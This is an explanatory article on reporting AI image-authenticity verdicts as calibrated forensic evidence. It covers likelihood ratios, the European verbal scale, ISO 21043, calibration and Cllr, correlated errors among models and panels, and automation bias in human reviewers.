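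A chatbot that is cautious about one picture may be confidently wrong about the next. Copilot found too little evidence to judge the state dinner picture, but ten days earlier it had leaned towards "real" on the golf-course picture. In 2025 both Copilot and Gemini had accepted a fabricated photograph of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, according to NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025). AFP traced the photograph to Gemini itself. To find out whether Copilot's caution helps distinguish real pictures from fake ones, someone would have to count how often it declines to judge each kind, as with the firearms examiners.

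There is evidence that newer models are better at recognising when they don't know. OpenAI published a comparison alongside Kalai and colleagues' paper, using short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only correct answers count, the older model scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it was wrong almost three times as often. In its "high" setting, the older model also called six of the Tow Center's ten photographs AI-generated. The comparison between the two models used text questions, so it doesn't show that GPT-5-thinking-mini would be equally careful with a photograph. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence on portraits almost equalled its accuracy, while several older models were far too confident.

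Sol gave its confidence as a number because the researchers asked for one. People who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real usually get an answer in words. Grok's "I'm sure" came in September 2026, when models like Sol were already available.

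## Writing the conclusion on a calibrated scale

When GPT-5.6 Sol called a portrait AI-generated in Kim and colleagues' test, that answer was 57 times as probable for an AI image as for a real photograph. An examiner could report this result in four forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Categorical | "This portrait is AI-generated." |
| Posterior probability | "This portrait is 98% likely to be AI-generated." |
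| Likelihood ratio | "This result is 57 times more probable if a generator made the portrait than if a camera took it." |
| Verbal level of support | "This result provides moderate support for a generator rather than a camera." |

The words "98%" and "moderate" sound very different, but both describe the same examination if half the pictures that reach the examiner are fake.

### Who favours which form

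A categorical conclusion suits someone who has to make a decision, such as an editor deciding whether to publish a picture. But the decision also depends on the other evidence and on how serious each kind of mistake would be, and the examiner usually knows neither. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) therefore considers categorical identifications to go beyond an assessment of the findings, and its 2015 guideline does not cover them.

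The US Department of Justice still allows firearms examiners to state something close to a categorical conclusion. Under its uniform language for testimony, an examiner may report a "source identification", meaning that the crime-scene bullet and a test bullet from the defendant's gun "originated from the same source". The examiner adds that they would not expect to find the same agreement in another source. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) describes this language as a replacement for categorical conclusions. But the examiner still attributes the bullet to one gun and gives no error rate, so a jury has little reason to think the examiner is less than certain.

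Chatbot users mostly want a posterior probability, and so do some researchers. *WildFakeToolBench*, a 2026 test of image detectors, includes a prompt that asks GPT-5.6 Luna for the probability, from 0 to 100, that an image is AI-generated or AI-manipulated. The model isn't told what share of the test images are fake, and the prompt forbids it to assume one. Nobody can follow that instruction exactly, because a posterior probability always depends on prior odds. The prompt also tells the model to answer 50 for an ambiguous image, which amounts to assuming that half the images are fake. On that assumption, an answer of 90 implies a likelihood ratio of 9. At a picture desk where 1 image in 100 is fake, the same ratio gives a probability of about 8% that the image is fake.

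Most forensic statisticians prefer the likelihood ratio, because it leaves the prior odds to whoever knows the rest of the case. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, ENFSI and the Forensic Science Regulator among the ratio's supporters. Guidance from SWGDAM (2025), a working group on DNA analysis, requires analysts in American laboratories to report the ratio whichever proposition it supports, unless they exclude someone outright.

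A verbal level of support expresses the ratio in words. Examiners use it most often when they have no data to calculate the ratio and assign it from experience instead.

### The European scale

ENFSI gives the following scale as an illustration, with two ways of phrasing each level. The last column shows where some of the AI results from earlier sections fall on the scale.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition | The findings are... | AI result |
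|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none for either | no help with the question | |
| 2–10 | weak | slightly more probable | Claude Fable 5 flags a portrait (4.4) |
| 10–100 | moderate | more probable | GPT-5.6 Sol flags a portrait (57) |
| 100–1,000 | moderately strong | appreciably more probable | Gemini 4 Carbon flags a recent news article (about 200) |
| 1,000–10,000 | strong | much more probable | Gemini 4 Carbon flags an English text from the main test (about 9,400) |
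| 10,000–1,000,000 | very strong | far more probable | |
| Over 1,000,000 | extremely strong | exceedingly more probable | |

If the findings favour the second proposition, the examiner turns the ratio upside down and uses the same words for that proposition.

Sol was among the best examiners of these portraits, but its flag rates only "moderate" on the scale. Allowing for chance, the ratio could be from about 11 to more than 2,000, or from "moderate" to "strong". The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* notes that examiners may report a range instead of one number. If a report has room for only one word, the word for the lower end of the range is safer.

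The stronger terms on the scale require very large tests. By the rule of thumb given earlier, an examiner that catches every fake and makes no errors on 300 genuine photographs can claim a ratio of about 100, the bottom of "moderately strong". "Strong" requires about 3,000 genuine photographs without an error and "extremely strong" about 3 million, and no chatbot's "I'm sure" is backed by tests of that size.

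The boundaries between phrases are conventions. In slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, the Netherlands Forensic Institute uses one phrase for every ratio from 100 to 10,000, so Gemini 4 Carbon's ratios of 200 and 9,400 would be described identically. ENFSI therefore wants the report to indicate the size of the ratio as well. It also tells examiners to work out the ratio before choosing the words, and to use the same scale for every type of evidence. A laboratory that called a ratio of 57 "moderate" for glass and "strong" for photographs would mislead a court that heard both.

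### ISO 21043

In June 2025, ISO published the interpretation and reporting parts of ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science. CEN, the European standards body, adopted the interpretation part the same month.

ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) applies to every forensic discipline and covers both opinions based directly on human judgement and opinions from a statistical model. A chatbot's bare verdict fits neither category well, but a ratio calculated from the chatbot's tested error rates fits the second.

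Under the standard, some direct classifications do not count as interpretation. For example, a chemist may simply name a substance if the method has no limits of selectivity or sensitivity that matter for the question. Some authenticity questions are close to this kind of classification. Swedish slides from NIST (2024) list "Is the document a genuine Swedish passport?" as a classification task that examiners can report against set criteria. An issuing authority knows exactly how it makes a passport. No comparable specification exists for a genuine photograph, and every AI examiner described so far makes errors, so an AI examiner's verdicts need interpretation.

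ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) requires reports to be accurate, clear, complete, impartial and suitable for their intended use, and sets rules for reviewing them. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) advises laboratories on how to conform to the standard using likelihood-ratio methods that have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions. Readers of an AI examiner's report that cites ISO 21043 should still ask for the calibration and validation data.

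### Do readers notice the difference?

The usual objection to likelihood ratios is that lay readers misunderstand them. Judges also misunderstand them, and Morrison and colleagues call *R v T*, a 2010 ruling by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, an infamous example. An earlier review they quote found that jurors may prefer numerical testimony but do not understand it well. Jurors put verbal expressions in roughly the right order but varied widely in how much weight they gave each one.

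Morrison and colleagues reply that the research does not show that likelihood ratios are harder to understand than the alternatives, and that the alternatives are logically faulty. The first point is fair, but it does not show that readers understand the ratios. The review found 17 papers with studies in which people received numerical likelihood ratios, and concluded that these papers do not show which format works best. None of the papers tested phrases such as "much more probable if", which appear on ENFSI's scale.

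Softer wording alone seems to have little effect. In experiments published in 2020, Brandon Garrett and colleagues gave mock jurors an attempted robbery case that rested mainly on a firearms examiner's comparison of a bullet with the defendant's gun. The researchers varied the wording of the examiner's conclusion and whether the defence cross-examined the examiner. Cross-examination made little difference to people's decisions. Pompedda and colleagues later gave the same case to GPT-4o, 200 times in each of 28 versions. Some versions included a cross-examination of the examiner, and some gave the model PCAST's critical report on forensic science. The GPT-4o column below, calculated from their counts, covers the versions with neither.

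| Examiner's wording | People voting guilty | GPT-4o voting guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 0% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 39% | 0.5% |
| Markings "consistent with" the gun, class characteristics in "complete agreement" | 55% | 24% |
| Identification, meaning "more likely than not" | 60% | 38% |
| Simple identification | 61% | 49% |
| Identification to "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | about 73% |
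| Justice Department wording | 62% | 76% |

Some judges had required the phrase "more likely than not" to restrain examiners, but people convicted almost as often on that wording as on the Justice Department's. They also gave nearly the same average probability that the defendant had fired the gun, 69.5% and 69.3%. Only "cannot be excluded" and "inconclusive" made much difference.

GPT-4o distinguished the wordings far more sharply than jurors did, which Pompedda and colleagues regard as a possible advantage. But it convicted much more often when the examiner added "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" to a simple identification, even though the phrase adds no evidence. Its overall conviction rate was 9.4%, but it convicted far more often when nobody challenged the examiner than it did with a cross-examination (4 times in 2,800) or PCAST's report (once in 2,800). These results concern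 an old model, but they are a warning to anyone who asks a chatbot to explain a forensic report, since the wording may affect its answer as much as the findings do.

Some readers take "weak support", a phrase from the bottom of the scale, as evidence against the proposition it supports. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect left a shoe mark, then hears of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The juror's probability should rise to 82%. If it falls to 40% instead, the juror has treated the finding as if its ratio were 0.67.

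The psychologist Kristy Martire tested numerical and verbal versions of such statements on mock jurors, including a shoe-mark ratio of 4.5, according to the National Association of Science Writers. In an experiment with 404 participants that she and her colleagues published in 2014, people given numbers changed their beliefs by closer to the amount the expert intended than people given words, a table or a visual scale. They also tended least to treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

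ENFSI warns of the same misunderstanding and asks examiners to add a comment where it might occur. The risk is considerable for AI examiners because many of their verdicts belong in the "weak" band. An editor who reads that Fable's flag gives "weak support" for an AI generator may conclude that the portrait is probably real. It would be clearer to write that the result is 4.4 times more probable for an AI image than for a camera photograph and is not evidence that the portrait is genuine.

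### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A detector's raw score, usually between 0 and 1, is not yet a likelihood ratio. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that converting the score to an unlimited scale does not make it one.

*Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, a 2014 paper on voice comparison, describes the data that the conversion requires. The examiner runs the same system on many items that resemble the one in the case and whose true answers are known, and keeps each score with its label. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then fits a straight line that converts a score into the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

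ln LR = a × score + b

If the calibration set contains unequal numbers of fake and real items, the examiner has to subtract ln(fakes / reals) from the fitted result. Otherwise, a set with six fakes for every real photograph would make every ratio six times too high.

The line is easiest to calculate if the scores for real and fake items form two bell curves of equal width. Negroni and colleagues give the formulas for this case:

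a = (mean for fakes − mean for reals) / (standard deviation)²

b = −a × (mean for fakes + mean for reals) / 2

Suppose an image detector gives scores from 0 to 100. Genuine photographs average 30, AI images average 60, and the standard deviation is 15 for both. Then a = 30/225 = 0.133 and b = −6, which gives these ratios:

| Detector's score | ln LR | Likelihood ratio | On the European scale |
|---|---|---|---|
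| 30 | −2 | 1/7.4 | weak support for a camera |
| 45 | 0 | 1 | no support for either |
| 60 | 2 | 7.4 | weak support for AI |
| 75 | 4 | 55 | moderate support for AI |

A score of 95 would give a ratio of about 790, but that figure should not go into a report. In a calibration set of 300 genuine photographs, probably at most one would score above 75, so above that score the ratio depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A careful laboratory caps its ratios at a level its test data can support.

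Calibration data also have to match the case. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) makes this point about threatening letters, for which comparable texts may be rare. The expert has to choose the texts, test that choice for every case and justify it in the report.

An image detector can miss most fakes from a new generator if it is not recalibrated. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) tested three open detectors on 2,000 Flickr photographs and 2,000 images from GPT-Image-2, which was released after the detectors were trained. One detector, Community Forensics, flagged only 7.5% of the fakes and one real photograph. Its scores did separate the two groups, but at a point far below its usual cutoff, so a user would have read the scores for most of the fakes as "real".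 Recalibration could have recovered much of the information in those scores.

### Checking the calibration

A calibrated ratio can still be wrong, so the examiner has to check it on items not used in the fitting. AUC cannot serve as this check because it depends only on how the detector ranks the items. Squaring every ratio would leave the AUC unchanged, but a ratio of 57 would become 3,249 and its label would change from "moderate" to "strong".

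Forensic scientists use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over reals]

Here the ratios are in favour of "fake". A perfect system scores 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gives no information and scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than no report.

For example, a system might give two fakes likelihood ratios of 50 and 5, and two real photographs ratios of 0.1 and 2. The penalties are 0.03 and 0.26 for the fakes and 0.14 and 1.58 for the real photographs, so the Cllr is 0.50. If the system gave the second real photograph a ratio of 200 instead of 2, it would make the same mistake much more strongly, and the Cllr would rise to 2.02. A count of errors would stay the same, so Cllr penalises overclaiming far more heavily than a count does.

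With the ratios for Sol's two verdicts, the same formula gives 0.34 on the portraits in Kim and colleagues' test. That figure makes Sol look better than it is, because the ratios were calculated from the same portraits.

Negroni and colleagues applied this approach to synthetic speech. They trained five small detectors, each to recognise one fault, such as jumps in pitch or an overly smooth sound. They calibrated each detector's score to give a likelihood ratio and added the logarithms of the five ratios. The sum is correct only if the five findings are independent, but it worked better than the two other ways of combining them. The best Cllr was 0.638, so the system was informative but not very strong.

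The choice of calibration data mattered more than the method. Negroni and colleagues tried four calibration sets, and only one gave a Cllr below 1. It was a shared set containing several kinds of fake speech from the same collection as the test recordings, and 50 recordings of each kind were enough. The other three sets, including one made from artificially damaged speech and one from an older collection, gave ratios that were worse than no information, even though the detectors were the same. In real casework, nobody can be sure of having fakes so similar to the recording in question.

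### What "95% confident" is worth

A language model's stated confidence is even less suitable as a likelihood ratio than a detector's score. It usually reflects how sure the model is of its verdict, includes unstated prior odds, and may depend little on the evidence. Kim and colleagues report that one of the three best models from June 2026 accepted an AI-generated portrait as natural with a confidence of 95.

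*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which most of the confidence scores language models gave were between 80 and 100. Models stayed overconfident when researchers degraded the images, and many pictures that people want checked are degraded. However, one study found that in models trained on human ratings, stated confidence could be better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities.

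A model's confidence can also depend little on its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's confidence in what it saw barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to improve its calibration. Training can therefore bring confidence closer to accuracy on average without tying it to the evidence in a particular picture.

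Asking the model for the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, as in the earlier neutral question to the AI examiner, separates the findings from the prior odds. But the answers are still estimates, and human experts aren't very good at these either. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how common certain features were were off by an average of 20 percentage points. If the true probabilities are 90% and 5%, the ratio is 18. Overestimating the second by 20 points reduces the ratio to 3.6.

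The solution is to treat stated confidence as a raw score and test it. Suppose an insurer tests its AI examiner on 400 photographs of household goods with damage added by AI editing software, and on 600 genuine photographs of damaged goods. The results, which are invented, might be:

| Answer and stated confidence | Edited photographs | Genuine photographs | LR for "edited" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edited", 90 or more | 240 (60%) | 12 (2%) | 30 |
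| "Edited", below 90 | 40 (10%) | 48 (8%) | 1.25 |
| "Unaltered", below 90 | 60 (15%) | 120 (20%) | 0.75 |
| "Unaltered", 90 or more | 60 (15%) | 420 (70%) | 0.21 |

When this examiner answers "edited" with 95% confidence, the insurer can report a likelihood ratio of about 30. If 1 claim in 100 involves an edited photograph, the probability that this claim does is 23%. An answer of "edited" with 80% confidence provides almost no evidence of editing.

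### A model report

ENFSI asks for the propositions, the items, the information the examiner relied on, the findings, their evaluation and a warning that new information may change the conclusion. The report below adds what an AI examiner needs. It concerns a photograph of a cracked television and uses the invented test above.

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the features of this image help to show whether someone edited part of it with AI software? |
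| Propositions | 1: someone edited part of the photograph with AI software. 2: the photograph is an unaltered phone picture that a messaging service has compressed. |
| Item | One JPEG file, received on 2 December 2026. The context manager kept the original and made a working copy. |
| Examiner | The report names the model, its version, the prompt and the settings. They are the same as in the validation test. Memory and web search were off. |
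| Information seen | First, the working copy and the standard question. After the examiner had locked its first answer, the fact that a messaging service had compressed the file. The answer did not change. |
| Information withheld | The customer's name and history, the value of the claim, the insurer's suspicions and another detector's score. |
| Findings | The examiner answered "edited" with a confidence of 95. It noted that the cracks stop at the edge of a reflection and that the cracked area has less noise than the rest of the screen. |
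| Strength | This answer is about 30 times more probable if proposition 1 is true than if proposition 2 is true. It provides moderate support for proposition 1 rather than proposition 2. |
| Error rates | In the test, the examiner gave this answer, with a confidence of 90 or more, for 240 of 400 edited photographs and 12 of 600 genuine ones. Allowing for chance in the second figure, the ratio could be between about 17 and 58. |
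| Limits | The test covered three editing programs. The result does not show who edited the photograph, whether the television is really broken, or whether the picture shows the customer's television. |
| Use | The ratio is not the probability that someone edited the photograph, which also depends on the rest of the evidence. New information about the file may change this conclusion. |

The ratio of 30 applies to the examiner's answer as a whole. A human colleague can use the remarks about cracks and noise to see where to look, but nobody has measured how often these features occur in real and edited photographs. Giving the features their own ratios and multiplying those by 30 would count the same evidence twice.

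The choice of propositions also limits the conclusion. ENFSI points out that both propositions may be false, and that a likelihood ratio compares only those two. If the customer photographed somebody else's broken television, the picture is unaltered but the claim is still dishonest. An examiner also should not choose a far-fetched alternative because it produces a larger ratio. For example, "the photograph came from a studio camera" would be easy to rule out, but nobody in the case has suggested it.

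### When to answer "inconclusive"

The label "inconclusive" often covers two different results. In the insurer's test, an answer of "edited" with a confidence of 80 has a ratio of 1.25. That is a measured result, and the report should state that the findings do not help to choose between the propositions. If the examiner has no basis for a ratio, the examiner cannot evaluate the findings under ENFSI's guideline, and the report should state that instead. Readers can then tell whether a better test might help.

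An examiner has no basis for a ratio if the picture is too poor to examine or if no suitable test data exist. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloned voices that would work equally well for pictures. The laboratory first checks whether the detector's validation covers the language, recording channel, compression and other conditions of the case. If not, the laboratory makes its own real and synthetic recordings under similar conditions and tests the detector on them. If it cannot do that, it reports the recording's origin as inconclusive and leaves out the raw score.

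Their experiment also shows the danger of using a valid ratio to answer the wrong question. A forensic voice examiner compared 20 Czech recordings with genuine samples of the same speakers' voices, using software that calculated a ratio for "same speaker" against "different speaker". Four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. ElevenLabs' voice-cloning service had generated four other recordings entirely. Two of these received 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic, despite instructions to consider the possibility. On ENFSI's scale, both ratios would count as "moderate support" that the speaker was the same person. A good clone should sound like that person, so the ratio is little help in deciding whether a human was speaking. Malinka and colleagues want laboratories to report the speaker's identity and the recording's origin separately. The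 study had one examiner and few recordings, so it shows that this mistake can happen, but not how often.

A verdict of "real" often deserves the same caution. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested four models, now about a year old, on the kind of photographs that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. None of the models classified any of the 200 authentic photographs as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect. If the two propositions are that an image came from a camera or from that generator, a "real" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.941 = 1.06 in favour of the camera, so the report should say that the verdict supports neither proposition.

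The models' "fake" verdicts are not conclusive either, even though the models made no errors on authentic photographs. Ali gives 1.83% as the upper limit for the true error rate after no errors in 200. With a hit rate of 5.9%, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 3.2, so an examiner could safely report such a verdict as "weak support" at most.

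## Having the verdict checked

A second opinion can strengthen a verdict, but only if the second examiner doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two AI examiners each flag 5% of genuine photographs as fake. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of genuine photographs. If the second repeats 60% of the first's errors, both will flag 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%, twelve times as many.

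Shared errors also lower the likelihood ratio for two flags. Suppose each examiner flags 80% of fakes and 5% of authentic items, so one flag has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the examiners are independent, two flags have a ratio of 16 × 16 = 256. If they share 60% of their false alarms, the ratio for two flags is at most 0.80 / 0.03 = 27, even if the second examiner catches every fake the first one caught. A report that multiplied the two ratios would overstate the evidence almost tenfold.

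Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example with shared errors, ρ is about 0.58. The error rates appear in both terms, so an accurate second examiner can be more useful than one that is merely different from the first.

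### What each check can catch

Someone who doubts an AI examiner's verdict has several ways to check it:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | Answers that vary from run to run | Anything the model gets wrong every time |
| Reworded question | Answers that depend on the wording | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
| Different model | Quirks of the first model | Fakes that are hard for all current models |
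| Sensor noise | A picture, or part of one, that lacks the claimed camera's noise pattern | Edits to pictures too compressed to keep the pattern |
| Metadata | A date, device or editing history that contradicts the claim | Forged or missing metadata |
| Provenance record | AI use or editing that the record lists | Fakes that never had a record, or lost it |
| Human expert | Implausible scenes and badly chosen tests | Fakes without visible flaws, and errors the expert adopts from the AI |

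Running the same model again takes little effort and is worth doing, since GPT-5.4 changed about one answer in nine when Kim and colleagues repeated an unchanged prompt. But five identical answers show only that the model is consistent, and all five could be wrong.

A reworded question is more useful if it reverses the original. The insurer with the dented car could ask in one session whether the photograph is unaltered and in another whether someone edited it. If a model answers "yes" to both, the insurer knows one answer is wrong without knowing whether the photograph was edited. Gorbett and colleagues tried this on text with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. When two models both accepted a false statement, they also both accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, at least one model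 did not contradict itself, so the reversed question could not expose the shared error.

A check by a different method is the most likely to be independent because it uses different evidence. The noise pattern of a phone's sensor, for example, doesn't depend on whether a scene looks natural. But tools that seem separate can share parts. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built from three image detectors that together produce five scores. Three of the scores come from versions of the same detector, which all prepare the image in the same way, so if that step fails on an image, all three scores are lost. In one test, four scores were missing and the fifth indicated "real", yet the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Singh and colleagues' remedy is to withhold a verdict unless at least two differently built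 detectors have returned a score.

Wu and colleagues' system, described earlier, has a related safeguard. Four of its five networks share a base model, and the fifth uses a different one to make its errors less like those of the other four. If the fifth network and the highest-resolution network agree with high confidence, the system shifts its result towards theirs, even if the other three disagree.

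Provenance records, such as the C2PA standard's Content Credentials, attach a signed history to a file. Only cooperating companies add these records or invisible watermarks, and a screenshot is enough to remove the records. Tan and colleagues, who tested models on photographs from consumer disputes, write that a forger can remove a watermark by having a second image model repaint the picture slightly.

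An independent method can also be useless. When Tan and colleagues tried three older specialised detectors on their 1,200 fakes, the detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of them. Anyone who adds a tool as a check needs to validate it as carefully as they would the first examiner.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Asking a second chatbot is probably the most common check, but Tan and colleagues' test shows that it can add little. Their four models came from three companies, and each judged the same 1,400 photographs. The correlation between any two models' correctness was between 0.66 and 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that this share would have been 9.9% if the models' errors had been independent.

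That comparison treats every fake as equally hard to detect, although the models caught nearly all the images from one generator and hardly any from another. If the models' errors were independent within each generator's images, their published detection rates would imply that all four miss about 29% of the fakes. Most of the excess in shared misses therefore comes from generators whose images every model detects poorly. The insurer is still at risk, because a forger can choose such a generator. The best single model caught 58% of the fakes, and 61% were caught by at least one of the four, so adding the other three raised detection by about three percentage points.

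Newer models won't necessarily be more independent than these, which are about a year old. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

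Choosing a model from another developer helps only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 open models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgements. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so users would do better to test particular pairs than to choose by developer.

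### Panels and debates

A panel of many models has the same problem. A standard formula converts k examiners whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Different prompts and settings barely changed this. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. By the same formula, the four models that examined consumer photographs were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.3 independent votes.

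Models that answer questions about pictures do no better. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 vision-language models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right but models with similar errors outvoted it. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answers can't tell which one.

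Disagreement within a panel can still be informative. If the insurer's three models split two to one, the photograph deserves a closer look. But it is a mistake to treat three matching answers as three pieces of evidence.

Some systems let the models read and answer each other's arguments before they vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared such debates with a control in which the same models reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Each group was three copies of one small open model, and the questions were all text. Debate raised accuracy over a simple vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

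After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided the group, three debating copies of a model were worth 1.02 to 1.07 votes, while copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. A debate transcript can make the agreement look better reasoned than it is. When a copy changed its answer after reading the others, it had often settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning. For one model, this happened in 65.4% of changes, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone.

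These results fit a theoretical argument in *Debate or Vote* (2025). In its model, a majority vote amplifies even a small lead for the right answer, while debate doesn't change the average debater's expected accuracy. The vote has this effect only if the voters are independent, so anyone using a panel of models should save each model's verdict before any model reads another's.

### When a person reviews the AI's answer

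People make different mistakes from AI examiners, which makes them promising reviewers. Tan and colleagues also gave their photographs to 136 people without forensic training. The correlation between their correctness and any one model's was only 0.26 to 0.34. It may be low partly because each photograph had only about two human judgements on average, which makes the human results noisy. But the reasons people gave suggest that they also looked for different things. All four models confidently called a fake photograph of burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes real, citing features such as natural lighting. One participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt toast with good tomatoes.

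The participants were not good examiners on their own. They flagged 65.4% of fakes and 35.8% of genuine photographs, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of genuine receipts, often because of the creases and warping that real paper has. In 15.2% of cases, most of the people and most of the models were wrong. The study doesn't show how trained examiners would perform, or whether people would stick to their own judgement after seeing the AI's answer.

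*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (August 2025), the study with random scores mentioned earlier, tested for both automation bias and contextual bias.

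The 149 participants, American adults recruited online, acted as facial examiners. In each of two tasks, they rated, from 1 to 7, how similar each of three innocent candidates looked to an offender, and then chose one candidate or "none of them".

In the automation task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the context task, participants were told that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery and one had served in the military. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies to the faces at random. The percentages below cover only participants who chose a candidate, 110 in the first task and 84 in the second.

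| Information beside the face | Average similarity | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces seemed, but not whom people chose. The criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings and a large one on the choices. The two tasks can't show whether stories are more dangerous than scores, because the first used only white faces and the second only Black faces, and most participants were white. All three scores were also fairly high, so none of them clearly ruled a candidate out. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on an attention check. The researchers think inattention weakened the effects, and it may be why people didn't treat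 being in prison as an alibi.

Trained professionals can be affected much more strongly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The paper also reviews an experiment in which wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The problem may therefore be seeing any verdict at all, as it was for the FBI's verifiers.

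Reviewers do not always defer to the AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court filings with an AI assistant adopted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. A filing either contains a required document or doesn't, so a reviewer can check the assistant's answer against the page. A reviewer looking at a good fake photograph has much less to check.

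### Looking before or after

Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer create a record of what they thought without it. This doesn't guarantee a better final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes such a rule for accountants, but calls it an open question whether the rule reduces harmful reliance on AI or makes people cling to their own mistakes.

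Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs that people cling to their own answers. They reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

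Berger and colleagues compared this kind of advice with a procedure that never shows anyone the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge the item separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. This procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

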